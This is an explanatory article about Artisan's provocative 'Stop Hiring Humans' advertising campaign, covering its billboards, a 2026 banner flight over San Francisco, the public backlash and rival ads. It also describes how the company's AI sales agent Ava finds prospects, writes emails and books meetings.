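# Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" banner over San Francisco and the campaign behind it

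## The banner flight of 29 April 2026 and the company behind it

"Stop Hiring Humans" is an advertising slogan that Artisan, a San Francisco startup, used from October 2024 until August 2026. Artisan sells an AI sales agent named Ava, which writes to potential customers on a company's behalf and books meetings with those who answer. The slogan first appeared on billboards in San Francisco, then in New York and London. On 29 April 2026, a plane towed a banner with the slogan over San Francisco, after Pinterest, Block and other large employers had begun to name AI as a reason for job cuts. Four months later, Artisan dropped the slogan and said it was hiring its first human for the sales job it had built Ava to do.

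### The flight

Most of what is known about the flight comes from a few posts on X and an IBTimes UK article that collected them, *'Stop Hiring Humans' Campaign Returns to San Francisco* (2026). The plane circled over the city, towing the three-word banner. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and whose X account also posts news flashes, announced the sighting with "JUST IN". X user Marc Lou wrote only "Only in San Francisco". The account PiQ joked that it would have been smarter to tow the banner with a drone, as Artisan's message still needed a human pilot. A day later Kevin Qi complained that the company had been "doing the same schtick for years now" and recalled seeing it in 2024.

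Artisan's advertising normally spreads this way. In IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* (2026), a follow-up from May, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, Artisan's co-founder and chief executive, explains that the people who pass an ad on the street matter less than the people who photograph it and repost it. A plane over a city suits that plan well because so many people below have phones. IBTimes UK gave no view counts for any of the posts, so its article doesn't show how far the pictures spread.

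The outlet ran the story under a headline about a city that "is no longer laughing", though the posts it reproduced are mostly jokes. The anger in the article predates the flight. Abby Connect, a Las Vegas receptionist service, had already bought bus-shelter ads in San Francisco with the words "Humanity: Stop firing humans". On a picket line in February, Ian Molloy, a paraeducator (classroom aide), had talked about the "existential dread" of living among AI billboards. The case for a change of mood therefore rests on layoffs and opinion polls. It may well be right, but a few posts chosen by one outlet cannot show how San Francisco reacted to the flight.

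IBTimes UK is inconsistent about the day of the flight, giving 29 April in its opening sentence and "Tuesday" near the end. But 29 April 2026 was a Wednesday, and the first posts are dated that day, so "Tuesday" looks like a mistake.

### Who sent the plane

The evidence linking Artisan to the flight is weaker than the coverage suggests. On the day of the flight, an X account called Neet News wrote that Artisan had expanded its billboard campaign and was "now flying banners above the city". IBTimes UK reproduced that post and called the stunt Artisan's latest provocation. Neither cited a source inside the company, included a comment from Carmichael-Jack or named the firm that flew the plane.

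No public statement by Artisan about the flight has turned up. The closest is *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, an essay that Carmichael-Jack (2026) published a few days later. He defends the slogan at length and puts the spending at $2 million, all of it on billboards in San Francisco and New York, but does not mention a plane. The original version may have mentioned one, because he revised the essay in August, and a sentence that IBTimes UK quoted from it in May now has slightly different wording.

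Still, Artisan is by far the most likely customer. The banner carried its slogan unaltered, and a critic or rival would have had good reason to change the words, as Abby Connect did. In *Growth*, a job advertisement from the spring of 2026, Artisan sought a marketer who could bring in customers through "bold stunts" and gave the billboards as its example. The timing also fits, as a new subway ad in New York and a new version of Ava both followed in May. This circumstantial evidence makes Artisan's involvement very probable but does not confirm it.

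Several plain facts about the flight remain unknown:

- who operated the plane
- what the flight cost
- what route it took, beyond circling over the city
- how high it flew and for how long
- whether it flew once or several times (Neet News wrote of "banners", which may only be loose wording)

### Towing a banner over a city

A banner plane usually takes off without its banner. The pilot trails a hook on a line, flies low over an open field and catches a loop of rope that a ground crew has strung between two poles, which pulls the banner off the ground behind the plane. The pilot normally drops the banner before landing, though a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide to banner towing also covers landing with it attached. Under section 91.311 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a pilot needs a certificate of waiver from the FAA to tow anything except a glider or an unpowered ultralight.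 CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules, showed the same wording in February 2026. The FAA can grant a waiver for a single operation or a series of related ones, and its order *Section 1. Regulatory Waivers and Authorizations* makes the holder responsible for following the waiver's terms. The ordinary height rule for built-up areas requires a plane to stay 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet, which means flying at more than 2,000 feet near the 1,070-foot Salesforce Tower. San Francisco International Airport also sits under Class B airspace, the most tightly controlled class around American airports. This airspace spreads outward in tiers, and a pilot needs clearance from air traffic control to enter any of them. Banner companies tend to charge by the hour, commonly between several hundred and a couple of thousand dollars for a simple banner of letters, but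 this rough range doesn't show what this flight cost.

Even at the top of that range, a plane is cheap compared with a good San Francisco billboard. The city's voters banned new billboards in March 2002, according to Il Foglio's *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (2026). All of the roughly 1,500 existing spaces are taken, and the best cost up to $3 million a year, with waiting lists that can run to months. A plane lets an advertiser reach people across the city for an afternoon without that wait.

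### Artisan

Artisan, also known as Artisan AI, dates from 2023. Carmichael-Jack, who is from Surrey, England, was 21 when he founded it, according to the local news site Gazetteer SF. Two years later he was living with two colleagues, including chief product officer Sam Stallings, in a Russian Hill apartment that doubled as a workspace.

Sources differ on who founded Artisan, mostly because one founder left early. BusinessCloud, a British business site, named Carmichael-Jack's co-founder as Rupert Dodkins, who has a doctorate in astrophysics from Oxford and left in May 2024, before the first billboard went up. The company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Artisan*, lists the active founders as Carmichael-Jack and Stallings, who leads product and engineering. In September 2026, Il Foglio still described the founders as an Englishman and an astrophysicist.

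Y Combinator is a startup accelerator, a firm that invests a modest sum in very young companies in return for shares, coaches them for about three months and then presents them to other investors. Artisan went through it in the winter of 2024. On 9 April 2025, Carmichael-Jack (2025) announced the company's largest known funding round in *Artisan raises $25M series A*. Glade Brook Capital led the $25 million round. A Series A is usually a startup's first big round from professional investors. HubSpot Ventures, the investment arm of the sales and marketing software company HubSpot, also took part, and Y Combinator invested again.

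Sources disagree on how much Artisan has raised in total. Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*, gave the figure as $36 million, and the Artisan job advertisement has "$35M+". Subtracting the Series A leaves about $11 million for everything before it, but BusinessCloud had reported $21.1 million at the time of the first San Francisco campaign, months before the Series A. Both cannot be right, since $21.1 million plus the Series A would make about $46 million. The company's own figure is safer because startups have little reason to understate what they have raised.

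Artisan is a small company. AIM Research's *$25 Million Says You Shouldn’t Hire Humans*, from the spring of 2025, described a team of 35. The Artisan job advertisement listed 37 a year later, and the company's Y Combinator profile listed 50 by the autumn of 2026, with offices in San Francisco and New York. IBTimes UK reported in May 2026 that Artisan employed 35 people and wanted another 22, including salespeople. That headcount matches the 2025 figure and may be a year old. Artisan was hiring people throughout this period, which Carmichael-Jack has called "ironic".

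Artisan's income is best tracked by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions. ARR is a rate, not money already received, so a customer who signs up in November at $1,000 a month immediately adds $12,000 to it and removes that $12,000 by cancelling in January. In the job advertisement, Artisan put its ARR at more than $9 million, then at $9.5 million a few paragraphs later. The new marketer would be expected to help raise it above $25 million within twelve months.

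### What the company sells, and the words for it

Artisan works in outbound sales, which means contacting potential customers who haven't asked to be contacted, mostly by email, phone and LinkedIn. In many companies, a junior salesperson called a business development representative, or BDR, does the first stage of this work by finding possible customers, contacting them and booking meetings for the senior sellers who try to close the deal. The job is a common way into a sales career, and people often leave it quickly. Carmichael-Jack says BDRs stay around 14 months on average and blames burnout, but he gives no source for the number, and he uses it to help sell his product.

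Ava is meant to do much of a BDR's work. It is an AI agent, meaning software built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that carries out a task of several steps with little or no human direction. Artisan markets its agents as "AI employees" and also calls them Artisans. Its Y Combinator profile lists three. Ava handles outbound sales, Aaron answers visitors to a customer's website, and Aria gives product demonstrations.

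"Stop hiring humans" only makes sense as an instruction if there is something else to hire, so Artisan insists in its job advertisement that it is building "autonomous digital workers" rather than chatbots, and the launch post on its Y Combinator profile invites companies "to hire Ava". A company that does so gets a software subscription. It might then employ fewer BDRs, the same number, or more, and calling the software an "employee" does not establish which.

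The last term, rage bait, means material made to anger people so that they share it. Critics apply it to the campaign, which *The new rage bait* (Murray, 2025) calls a "masterful example". So does Carmichael-Jack, who told Startups Magazine that the goal "was always to rage bait" and that he did not actually want people to stop hiring humans. According to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, he said much the same to the San Francisco Standard in 2025. This admission makes the slogan hard to argue with, since it was meant to provoke angry replies, and makes it poor evidence of what the company believes about work.

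### Timeline, October 2024 to September 2026

- October 2024: Artisan launches the campaign in San Francisco, by IBTimes UK's dating.
- 10 December 2024: PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’* (2024) describes the ads on bus shelters, on the sides of buildings and above freeways.
- 9 April 2025: Artisan announces its $25 million Series A.
- 2025: The ads reach Times Square and bus stops in Midtown Manhattan, as The Post Millennial reported. They also cross the Atlantic to London, where they left many people "feeling quite queasy", according to Creative Moment's *AI is apparently trying to erase us*.
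- Early 2026: KQED finds Artisan's ads "mostly gone" from San Francisco.
- 23 April 2026: Carmichael-Jack appears on a podcast about hiring at startups, in an episode with the title Build Mode's *Don't stop hiring humans. Stop hiring the wrong humans* (2026).
- 29 April 2026: The plane tows the banner over San Francisco.
- 2 or 3 May 2026: Carmichael-Jack publishes his essay on the slogan. IBTimes UK gave the earlier date, and Artisan's website has the later one.
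- 7 May 2026: An ad with the words "Fire Steve. Hire Ava." appears in the New York subway. The date comes from an anonymous tracking site, in *Artisan's "Fire Steve, Hire Ava" NYC subway ad sparks AI backlash*, and is less secure than the others.
- 26 May 2026: Artisan launches Ava 2.0, a rebuilt version of its agent.
- August 2026: Artisan retires "Stop Hiring Humans" and says it is hiring its first human BDR.
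- 11 September 2026: An Italian advertising news site reports the replacement slogan, "Be More Human", in Spot and Web's *Dopo “Stop Hiring Humans”, Artisan cambia rotta* (2026).

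## The billboards in San Francisco, New York and London, October 2024 to March 2026

Artisan's first ads were mild, with slogans such as "Be more productive" and "Upskill with AI", and few people noticed them. The company later called that style "vanilla", according to IBTimes' *'Stop Hiring Humans'* (June 2025). Carmichael-Jack wrote on Artisan's blog that "nobody would care" about billboards as safe as everyone else's.

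Many of the other tech billboards in San Francisco were hard to understand. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) gives "Agents don't work without evals" as an example (evals are tests of an AI system). It quotes Louise Mozingo, who runs the urban design program at the University of California, Berkeley, as having "absolutely no idea what they're advertising". "Stop Hiring Humans" was easy to understand. Artisan wanted to reach the small number of people who buy sales software, but anyone who had a job or was looking for one could take the words personally.

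### The first ads

Broke-Ass Stuart (2025), a San Francisco site, dates the start of the campaign to December 2024 rather than October, but the ads were already up when the national press began covering the campaign that December. *'Anti-human' pro-AI billboards spark public outrage (but that's the point)*, published that month on the design site Creative Bloq, reproduces an X post of 9 November with the words "Hire Artisans", and its writer had noticed the billboards a month earlier.

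Gazetteer SF's early report, *Tech company Artisan is really leaning in*, describes an ad in SoMa, a central district full of startups, that paired the slogan with "Interview Ava, the AI BDR". The reporter had to guess what BDR stood for. An ad on a shelter for Muni, the city's transit service, had a line about hangovers, and Carmichael-Jack had posted a picture of it himself. Many of the ads showed Ava as a computer-generated woman, sometimes with lasers shooting from her eyes.

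Artisan ran jibes at office workers alongside the main slogan and wrote new ones for New York and London. BusinessCloud has the fullest list of the San Francisco lines.

| Wording | City | What it implies about human workers |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop Hiring Humans", often with "The Era of AI Employees Is Here" | All three | Employing people is a habit that companies should drop |
| "Hire Artisans, not humans" | San Francisco | A person and a program are applying for the same job, and the person should lose |
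| "Artisans won't come into work hungover" | San Francisco | People turn up unfit to work |
| "Artisans won't complain about work-life balance" | San Francisco | Wanting time away from work is whining |
| "Artisans are excited to work 70+ hours a week" | San Francisco | A good worker would gladly give up evenings and weekends |
| "Artisan's Zoom cameras will never 'not be working' today" | San Francisco | Remote staff lie about broken cameras |
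| "Your next BDR isn't human" | New York | The job will survive, but no person will have it |
| "Artisans don't spend half of the year on holiday" | London | Paid leave is idleness |
| "Artisans don't 'WFH' from Ibiza" | London | People who work from home are really at the beach |
| "Humans are so 2023" | London | People have gone out of fashion |
| "Ava took my job and did it better" | London | The person who lost the job deserved to lose it |

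Almost none of the billboard lines concern sales, and most, such as the one about never having a hangover, would be true of any software. Only "Ava took my job and did it better" claims that Ava does good work, and that line appeared as a mock review with a zero-star rating. The jibes share the point of view of a manager who suspects the staff of slacking. In *Humans Alarmed at AI Company's "Stop Hiring Humans" Billboards*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Frank Landymore treated this as the real offence. In his reading, Artisan had openly admitted that managers want to be rid of workers, a wish that larger tech companies take care to disguise.

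Tina Sang, Artisan's chief of staff, later told Gazetteer SF that everyone at the company thought the headline was obviously "tongue-in-cheek". But to get the joke, a reader had to know that Artisan was a small company whose product wrote sales emails, and that it was hiring people itself, which someone waiting for a bus would not have known. Artisan's website was tamer than its posters and described AI employees that "work alongside humans to automate the majority of their work".

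### The anger of December 2024

The press began to take notice about two months after the launch. PetaPixel, a photography site, covered the ads on 10 December and cited a Reddit thread titled "Human-designed billboard wants people to stop hiring humans…". Two days later, an X account named AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes posted several photographs of the signs. According to Landymore, one that showed a dishevelled man beside a sign drew particular anger, in a city with a housing crisis and many homeless people. On Bluesky, one person compared an ad to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, and another wanted to "scream and throw bricks at it". By the time of Landymore's article, someone had smashed an Artisan poster at a bus stop and torn it down.

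David McGrane, who teaches advertising at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that his students, who were about to look for their first jobs, were "enraged" by the campaign. He was less impressed, saying that advertisers have been trying to get attention "by being obnoxious" for a century.

Reddit is a poor gauge of how much of this anger was spontaneous, because Artisan was encouraging it there. OOH Today, a trade site for outdoor advertising, reports that the company posted and reposted its own billboards on about 20 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The insults in reply were presumably real, but some of the threads existed only because Artisan had started them. Gizmodo's *AI Firm’s ‘Stop Hiring Humans’ Billboard Campaign Sparks Outrage* concluded that the ads were meant to make people mad and so grab headlines, and acknowledged ("I am writing about him, after all") that its own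 coverage was part of this.

In December Carmichael-Jack also opened a Reddit thread to take questions as the chief executive behind the billboards. The first reply Gazetteer SF found under one of his several question threads was "Oh hi, fuck you." In one thread he told users that Artisan "just does outbound sales over LinkedIn and email", a far smaller claim than the one on the posters. He also released a video in which he pretended to resign and hand the company to an AI chief executive.

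Sang said that the violence of the comments "rattled" everyone and left the team on edge for a while. The number of death threats is uncertain. BusinessCloud reported "hundreds of death threats and hate mail", which combines threats with ordinary abuse. OOH Today and IBTimes UK both reported "thousands" of death threats, and IBTimes UK attributed the number to Carmichael-Jack. All these figures probably came from the company, since it received the messages. It was also using the backlash as proof that the campaign had worked, which makes the totals doubtful but hardly casts doubt on whether people sent threats.

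### "Somewhat dystopian"

Carmichael-Jack gave reporters two quite different accounts of the ads that December. He texted SFGATE, a local news site, "They are somewhat dystopian, but so is AI," and added that the way the world works was changing. He laughed as he told the San Francisco Chronicle, "I actually don't think people should stop hiring humans," and said Artisan was hiring a lot of them.

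Gizmodo focused on Carmichael-Jack's use of the word "dystopian", which its writer took as a sign that Silicon Valley had stopped even pretending to make the world better. A few months later, Carmichael-Jack took the word back, telling BusinessCloud that he did not "actually think AI is dystopian" and that the goal was to automate work people don't enjoy. Gizmodo may therefore have based its argument on a remark he made for effect.

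The remark to the Chronicle is the more believable of the two, since Artisan had more than two dozen vacancies on LinkedIn when the ads reached New York. But it also meant that the slogan's author would not defend its literal meaning, even though Artisan kept printing the slogan.

### Manhattan

The ads reached New York in the spring of 2025. The Post Millennial's *'Stop hiring humans'* relays a New York Post report that the campaign had spread there "last month". IBTimes cited that report in June, so the ads must have arrived by May. Artisan advertised in Times Square, at bus stops in Midtown and along the High Line, an elevated park on the West Side.

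The reaction was similar to the one in San Francisco. IBTimes UK quotes Reddit users who wrote "Rip them down" and "Vandalising has never felt so right" under a photo of a Times Square billboard. The second comment appears to be the one IBTimes quotes as "Vandalism has never felt so justifiable", so at least one of the two outlets did not copy it exactly. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University who has written a book on worker monitoring, said more calmly that such campaigns "force us to confront our attitudes towards human workers".

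By now Carmichael-Jack was giving a milder message in interviews. He told the New York Post that "we believe in hiring humans" for "work that humans actually want to do".

### London and the complaints to the regulator

In early June 2025 commuters at Old Street, the Underground station at the centre of London's startup district, passed a large display of purple Artisan posters. Many were on their way to SXSW London, a technology and arts festival. Artisan had adapted its copy for Britain, with a joke about spending half the year on holiday. The joke fits Britain, where full-time workers have a legal right to at least 28 days of paid leave, whereas American federal law guarantees none.

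In *Why the adverts trolling us about AI stealing our jobs*, a comment piece for The Independent, Helen Coffey describes seeing the slogan on a Northern line platform. She took it for a tasteless joke, then for anti-AI activism, because she thought nobody would advertise against employing people to commuters. On the train she saw the mock review from the worker Ava had replaced, and began to suspect that the campaign was genuine. She writes that her stomach turned over and her fist tightened, and concedes that the ad had therefore worked.

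Other responses were more mixed than the coverage suggests. Coffey mentions people "sharing their horror online" and then quotes Abid Tejani, a senior account executive at the analytics firm Primetag, who had called the campaign "triggering" and "emotional manipulation". BusinessCloud quotes much more of Tejani's post, in which he sounds closer to admiring. He wrote that the backlash was immediate but that "it worked", and that the brands that win make people feel something. Gemma Moroney, who co-founded the agency SHOOK, was also torn, writing in Creative Moment that the design was barely better than a PowerPoint slide but that the copywriting "bangs". She objected that advertisers who use an uncomfortable truth normally offer something hopeful as well, but Artisan did not.

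One of the campaign's London critics was a possible customer. Vasco Vaz Rodrigues, head of growth at the fraud-prevention company Trudenty, wrote on LinkedIn that he had spent that week looking for a tool to automate outbound sales, and that "That tool won't be Artisan." In a blog post the same month, Carmichael-Jack wrote, "Luckily, the people who were mad aren't our target audience." He said that Artisan sells to tech companies and that the vast majority of their employees loved the campaign. Vaz Rodrigues was mad, but he worked at a tech company and wanted this kind of product. He is only one buyer, and many others may have felt differently, but his post shows that the angry public and Artisan's potential customers overlapped.

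Some Londoners complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the British advertising industry funds to police its ads. An ASA spokesperson told UKTN that it had received multiple complaints, but the article doesn't give a number (*Artisan ad campaign sparks controversy in the UK*, 24 June 2025). The ASA decided that the ads might be controversial but were unlikely to cause "serious or widespread offence", and it took no further action.

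That phrase comes from the advertising code that the ASA enforces, under which an ad can be crude, tactless or upsetting to many people and still pass. The decision addressed only offence, not whether Ava can do a person's job or whether companies should replace their staff. Carmichael-Jack told UKTN that the campaign was "polarising" but "works", and that customer interest had jumped since the London launch.

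### Bernie Sanders's question

The best-known political reply came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Stephen Council (2025), in *Bernie Sanders calls out 2 San Francisco tech startups in 1 week*, reported for SFGATE that Sanders posted it to Instagram on 27 October 2025 with a blurry photo of an Artisan billboard. That was about six months before the plane flew. IBTimes UK quoted the reply in May 2026 as a post on X and gave no date, so a reader could mistake it for a response to that spring's stunts. Sanders probably posted the same text on both sites.

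Senator Bernie Sanders posted that billboards across the country were promoting the replacement of millions of jobs, called this a "Great idea", and asked how displaced workers would survive "when there are no jobs or income for them". By the next afternoon the post had almost 188,000 likes. Earlier that month, a document from his office launching a report on AI and jobs had accused "firms like Salesforce and Artisan" of advertising digital labor with the words "stop hiring humans", although the slogan was Artisan's, not Salesforce's.

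Sanders treated the billboard as a sincere statement of what the AI industry wants. Carmichael-Jack had denied this in interviews since the previous December, but many more people saw the slogan in the street than read his denials. Artisan was also still displaying the same message in the week of Sanders's post, on a wall at TechCrunch Disrupt, a large startup conference in San Francisco. Carmichael-Jack did not immediately respond when Council asked him for comment.

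### Rivals take the other side

By then other companies were using Artisan's slogan for their own purposes. McGrane described their reasoning to KQED: "If they're zigging, we will zag."

The tactic works because Artisan had already paid to make the phrase famous. Abby Connect, the Las Vegas receptionist service, changed "hiring" to "firing" on its bus-shelter ads, and anyone who knew the original understood the reply at once. An unknown company would normally need many ads to explain its position. The tactic also suits a market where products are hard to tell apart, because a rival can offer similar software with a kinder message to a buyer like Vaz Rodrigues, who wants automation but dislikes contempt for workers. Staff are also likely to welcome a new tool more readily if its maker hasn't called for their replacement.

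Nooks, a San Francisco company, competes with Artisan most directly. It sells software that researches clients and follows up on emails for salespeople. Its two billboards along Highway 101, the main road south to Silicon Valley, read "AI won't take your job …" and "But someone using Nooks will!" Daniel Lee, the chief executive, told KQED that "Sales is human" and compared selling to a game of chess in which his software plays alongside the salesperson. His billboards, however, imply that salespeople who don't use Nooks could lose their jobs to those who do.

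Linear, which makes software for teams of engineers and designers, adapted Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* to show God's hand reaching towards a cluster of computer cursors, above the words "Agents. At your command." Cristina Cordova, the chief operating officer, said the company wanted to avoid any suggestion of AI replacing people. By September 2026 the word "human" was so common in AI advertising that Il Foglio compared it to "plant-based" on airport food. The newspaper traced the fashion back to Artisan.

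### Abby Connect's other billboards

Nathan Strum, Abby Connect's chief executive, presented "Humanity: Stop firing humans" as a heartfelt answer to Artisan. "Something triggered me when I saw that," he told KQED. His company had launched an AI receptionist in June 2025. It books appointments, while human staff take harder calls, such as one from a patient with a toothache.

Abby Connect's campaign began in October 2025 with unsigned posters around San Francisco that carried lines such as "Humanity had a good run". They pointed to a website called Dear World, which had open letters about a coming collapse of white-collar work. A second wave of ads read "You're a bad parent. Let's fix that." and promoted NurtureOS, a fictitious app that would monitor children through smart-home devices and "calibrate" them. According to Hoodline's *Sin City Call Center Trolls San Francisco With ‘Bad Parent’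 Street Ads* (2025), Abby Connect revealed in early December that it was behind both sets of ads and that it was selling an AI receptionist.

Gazetteer SF's *Dear Abby*, a commentary published the day after the reveal, called the campaign hypocritical because Abby Connect had frightened and insulted people to get attention, just as Artisan had, and then presented itself as the humane alternative. Abby Connect had also offered local newsrooms the chance to be the first to name it as the company behind the posters. The writer predicted that other outlets would report the campaign "totally credulously", with earnest quotes from the company.

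The criticism of Abby Connect's methods is fair. Strum said his goal "wasn't to instill fear but to start a conversation", much as Carmichael-Jack had told the New York Post that his own campaign was "designed to start conversation". The prediction about the press was also partly right. KQED's March 2026 article describes the "Stop firing humans" ads and Strum's feelings about Artisan but mentions neither Dear World nor NurtureOS, and IBTimes UK repeated KQED's version a month later.

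Unlike Artisan, Abby Connect employs human receptionists and promises customers a person when the software falls short, so its slogan describes its business better than Artisan's did. It also has a commercial reason to defend human labor. According to Hoodline, Strum said that the ads had brought no immediate jump in sales and that he was aiming for longer-term results.

At the end of December, another set of posters, this time black and white, appeared for a company called Replacement.AI. Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* (2025) reports that they called people "Stupid. Smelly. Squishy" and promoted a children's chatbot named HUMBERT. The ads were satire, but San Franciscans had trouble recognizing them as such. Six months earlier in London, Coffey had made the opposite mistake, taking a real Artisan ad for activism.

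### Cakes and a lull

Artisan was meanwhile looking for a gentler approach. It sent sheet cakes to 20 startups in San Francisco. Each was printed with Ava's face, without the lasers, and a promise that she would make outbound sales "a piece of cake". Sang told Gazetteer SF that the cakes were friendly and "very neutral". "We definitely want to start shifting away from 'Stop hiring humans'", she said, towards something "more human-centric".

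The Gazetteer article is undated, but it refers to the 2024 campaign as last year's and mentions the London ads, so it comes from between June and December 2025. It probably dates from the second half of the year, because it says that Carmichael-Jack had recently turned 24, and Coffey gave Carmichael-Jack's age as 23 around the start of July. It is unclear whether Sang spoke before or after TechCrunch Disrupt. If she spoke before it, Artisan put the old slogan back on a wall within months of saying that it wanted to move on.

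To deliver the cakes, Sang's team wrote to startups on LinkedIn and had the most success with founders they already knew through Y Combinator. Larger companies had security at the door, and the team often did not know whom to send a cake to. Ava is designed to find the right person, but the team did this by hand because, Sang explained, "Ava works better at scale."

By 17 March 2026, when KQED published its article, Artisan's ads had mostly disappeared from San Francisco, but the people KQED interviewed were still bothered by them and by the AI billboards that had replaced them. Angélica Castro, a community health worker, said that the ads "make you feel like you're some sort of problem for being a human". Ian Molloy, the classroom aide who had talked of dread on the picket line, complained that much of the city's advertising addresses "a very small portion of San Francisco" while the future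 it promises will affect everyone. He wished that losing a job to AI did not mean going hungry or homeless. These are only two residents, and a reporter had asked them specifically about AI billboards, but neither was a potential customer for sales software and both took the message to be about themselves.

Artisan added asterisks to some of its newer billboards to soften them. The plane's banner, six weeks after KQED's article, had none.

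## What Artisan's sales agent does and how much of the job it covers

Ava, Artisan's sales agent, does most of a business development representative's writing and record-keeping but handles no phone calls. People did some of the harder tasks, such as answering a doubtful prospect, until May 2026, when Ava took them over. Nearly all the detail about how Ava works comes from Artisan. Researchers have tested similar software but not Ava.

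### From a contact list to a booked meeting

A new customer first describes its product and ideal buyer. According to the 2024 launch post on Artisan's Y Combinator profile, this takes a ten-minute chat, after which Ava copies text from the customer's website and builds a collection of facts to use in its emails. If the website's pricing page is out of date, Ava can put the wrong price into thousands of emails.

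Ava then chooses people to contact. In the launch post for Ava 2.0, Carmichael-Jack says the database has more than 250 million business contacts and 130 million local businesses. If an email address or phone number is missing, Ava runs a "waterfall" search, which checks more than 22 data sources one at a time until it finds a result. These records become outdated when people change jobs, and the first result isn't always the most recent. Even a database this large can have few contacts in the market a customer needs. AI Tools Atlas, a software directory, relays a complaint from a user who searched more than three million records for top executives in one market and found between three and seven. That market may have been very small, as many companies' markets are.

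Ava then researches each prospect, looking for news such as a funding round, a new executive, a change of software or a podcast appearance, and uses it to decide whom to write to and when. The obvious errors are relying on old news and confusing two people with the same name. A subtler problem is that accurate news may not show whether a company is likely to buy. A company with a new head of sales may be about to buy software or may have just frozen its budget, and a language model will write an equally confident opening line in either case.

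Ava writes emails using several language models, including ChatGPT's, according to Gazetteer SF. When a Reddit user suggested that the product was just "a fancy OpenAI wrapper" (a thin layer over another company's model), Carmichael-Jack replied with a shushing emoji. He told TechCrunch, in remarks that AIM Research reproduced, that he would "just cringe in pain" at the early emails, and he admitted that they were full of hallucinations (facts that the model had made up). Artisan then worked with Anthropic on much stricter prompts and had Ava draw on structured information from the customer. By spring 2025 the company put the rate at one hallucination in every 10,000 emails, but it did not explain how it counted them. The fix works better for facts about the seller, which the customer supplies, than for facts about the prospect, which Ava collects from the web.

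Email providers track how many of a sender's messages bounce and how many are reported as spam, and if either number is too high, the sender's messages start going to junk folders. Artisan says it manages this risk automatically by starting new addresses at low volumes, capping what each mailbox sends, testing addresses before use and monitoring complaints. The emails go out from the mailboxes of the customer's own salespeople, so a bad campaign can also hurt the delivery of their ordinary mail.

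It is unclear whether Ava still uses LinkedIn, which was one of its two channels in 2024. Carmichael-Jack's Ava 2.0 post lists email and phone steps, plus tasks for the human reps, but doesn't mention LinkedIn messages. Artisan still says on its website that Ava coordinates "email and social".

Ava reads replies, responds to questions and objections, and tries to arrange a meeting. A reply like "not this quarter" could be a polite no or an invitation to write again later, and Ava has to infer which. Ava might also promise something the seller can't deliver. Artisan's customers can require approval before any reply goes out and set rules for when a person takes over. They can also list people Ava must never contact, such as their own existing customers. A commenter on Product Hunt's *Ava 2.0* page thought that whether the system "knows when not to send" was the hard part and mattered more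 than volume.

Finally, Ava books the meeting. Artisan's website says in one place that Ava goes "back and forth" with the prospect until they find a time, and in another that it sends a link to the salesperson's calendar with "no back-and-forth needed". The prospect may still not turn up, or may have no budget and no say in the purchase, in which case a senior seller will have lost the hour.

### A BDR's week, task by task

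| Task | What Ava does | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people to contact | Searches the database, once a person has described the ideal buyer | Covered |
| Researching them | Collects news and company data, usually with nobody checking | Covered |
| Writing and sending emails | Writes, schedules and follows up | Covered |
| Messaging on LinkedIn | Unclear since Ava 2.0 | Partly covered |
| Answering replies | Handles routine ones and passes others to a person | Partly covered |
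| Judging whether a lead is worth a seller's time | Scores leads, but cannot hear hesitation on a call | Partly covered |
| Booking meetings | Books by email | Covered |
| Updating customer records | Syncs with the customer's database | Covered |
| Phoning prospects | Prepares the call list and talking points | Left to people |
| Meeting people at events or at their offices | Nothing | Left to people |

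Ava covers half of these ten tasks, but the tasks take very different amounts of time, so its share of the job could be more or less than half. It would do almost all the work of a BDR who only sends emails, but would leave much of the week's work to one who spends every afternoon on the phone.

In his essay on the slogan, Carmichael-Jack describes the second kind of BDR, whose job is to type a slightly altered opening line "eight hundred times a week". In a 40-hour week, that is one message every three minutes, with no time left for calls or research. Some BDRs probably do send 800 emails a week, but they use software that fills in templates, which companies had long before Ava. In those cases, Ava replaces that software as well as some human labor.

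Artisan has brought people back to make phone calls. Ava 2.0 came with a dialer, a program that connects human reps to prospects who have shown some interest. Ava queues the calls and supplies notes on each person. The dialer can also ring several numbers at once, so that reps spend less time waiting for an answer, and it has "Blitz rooms" where a team calls together while managers listen in. Carmichael-Jack presents the use of human callers as a matter of principle, describing a human voice on a cold call as something AI "is not good at and probably shouldn't be". Including a dialer is also a sensible product decision, because customers who want phone calls would otherwise have to buy one from another company.

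### From 10,000 contacts to 12 meetings

Here is what a month of Ava's work might look like. The response rate of about 1% comes from Artisan's Carmichael-Jack, who told TechCrunch it is ideal because customers get too little value below it and too many leads to handle above it. The other rates are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow.

| Stage | Rate | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
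| People Ava writes to | | Assumption | 10,000 |
| People whose inbox the emails reach | 90% | Assumption | 9,000 |
| People who reply | 1% | Carmichael-Jack's target | 90 |
| People who are interested | One in three | Assumption | 30 |
| Meetings booked | Half | Assumption | 15 |
| Meetings that take place | 80% | Assumption | 12 |

Ava writes to more than 800 people for each meeting held. No BDR could research 10,000 people in a month, which is the main reason to automate this work. At that volume, 8,910 people get emails they don't answer.

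The result depends on what counts as a response. If Carmichael-Jack meant only interested replies, the same calculation gives 36 meetings instead of 12. One Artisan customer, Bioaccess, reported a *positive* response rate of 1.2%, according to AI Tools Atlas, but that figure comes from a case study the vendor supplied. Carmichael-Jack wrote in April 2025 that the payments company SumUp was getting 8 to 15 positive replies a week. He didn't say how many people Ava had written to, so the rate can't be calculated.

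If each of the 9,000 people gets three emails, Ava sends 27,000 in the month. At Artisan's claimed error rate, about three of them would contain an invented fact, which most companies could tolerate. If the true rate were one in 100, 270 emails would contain one.

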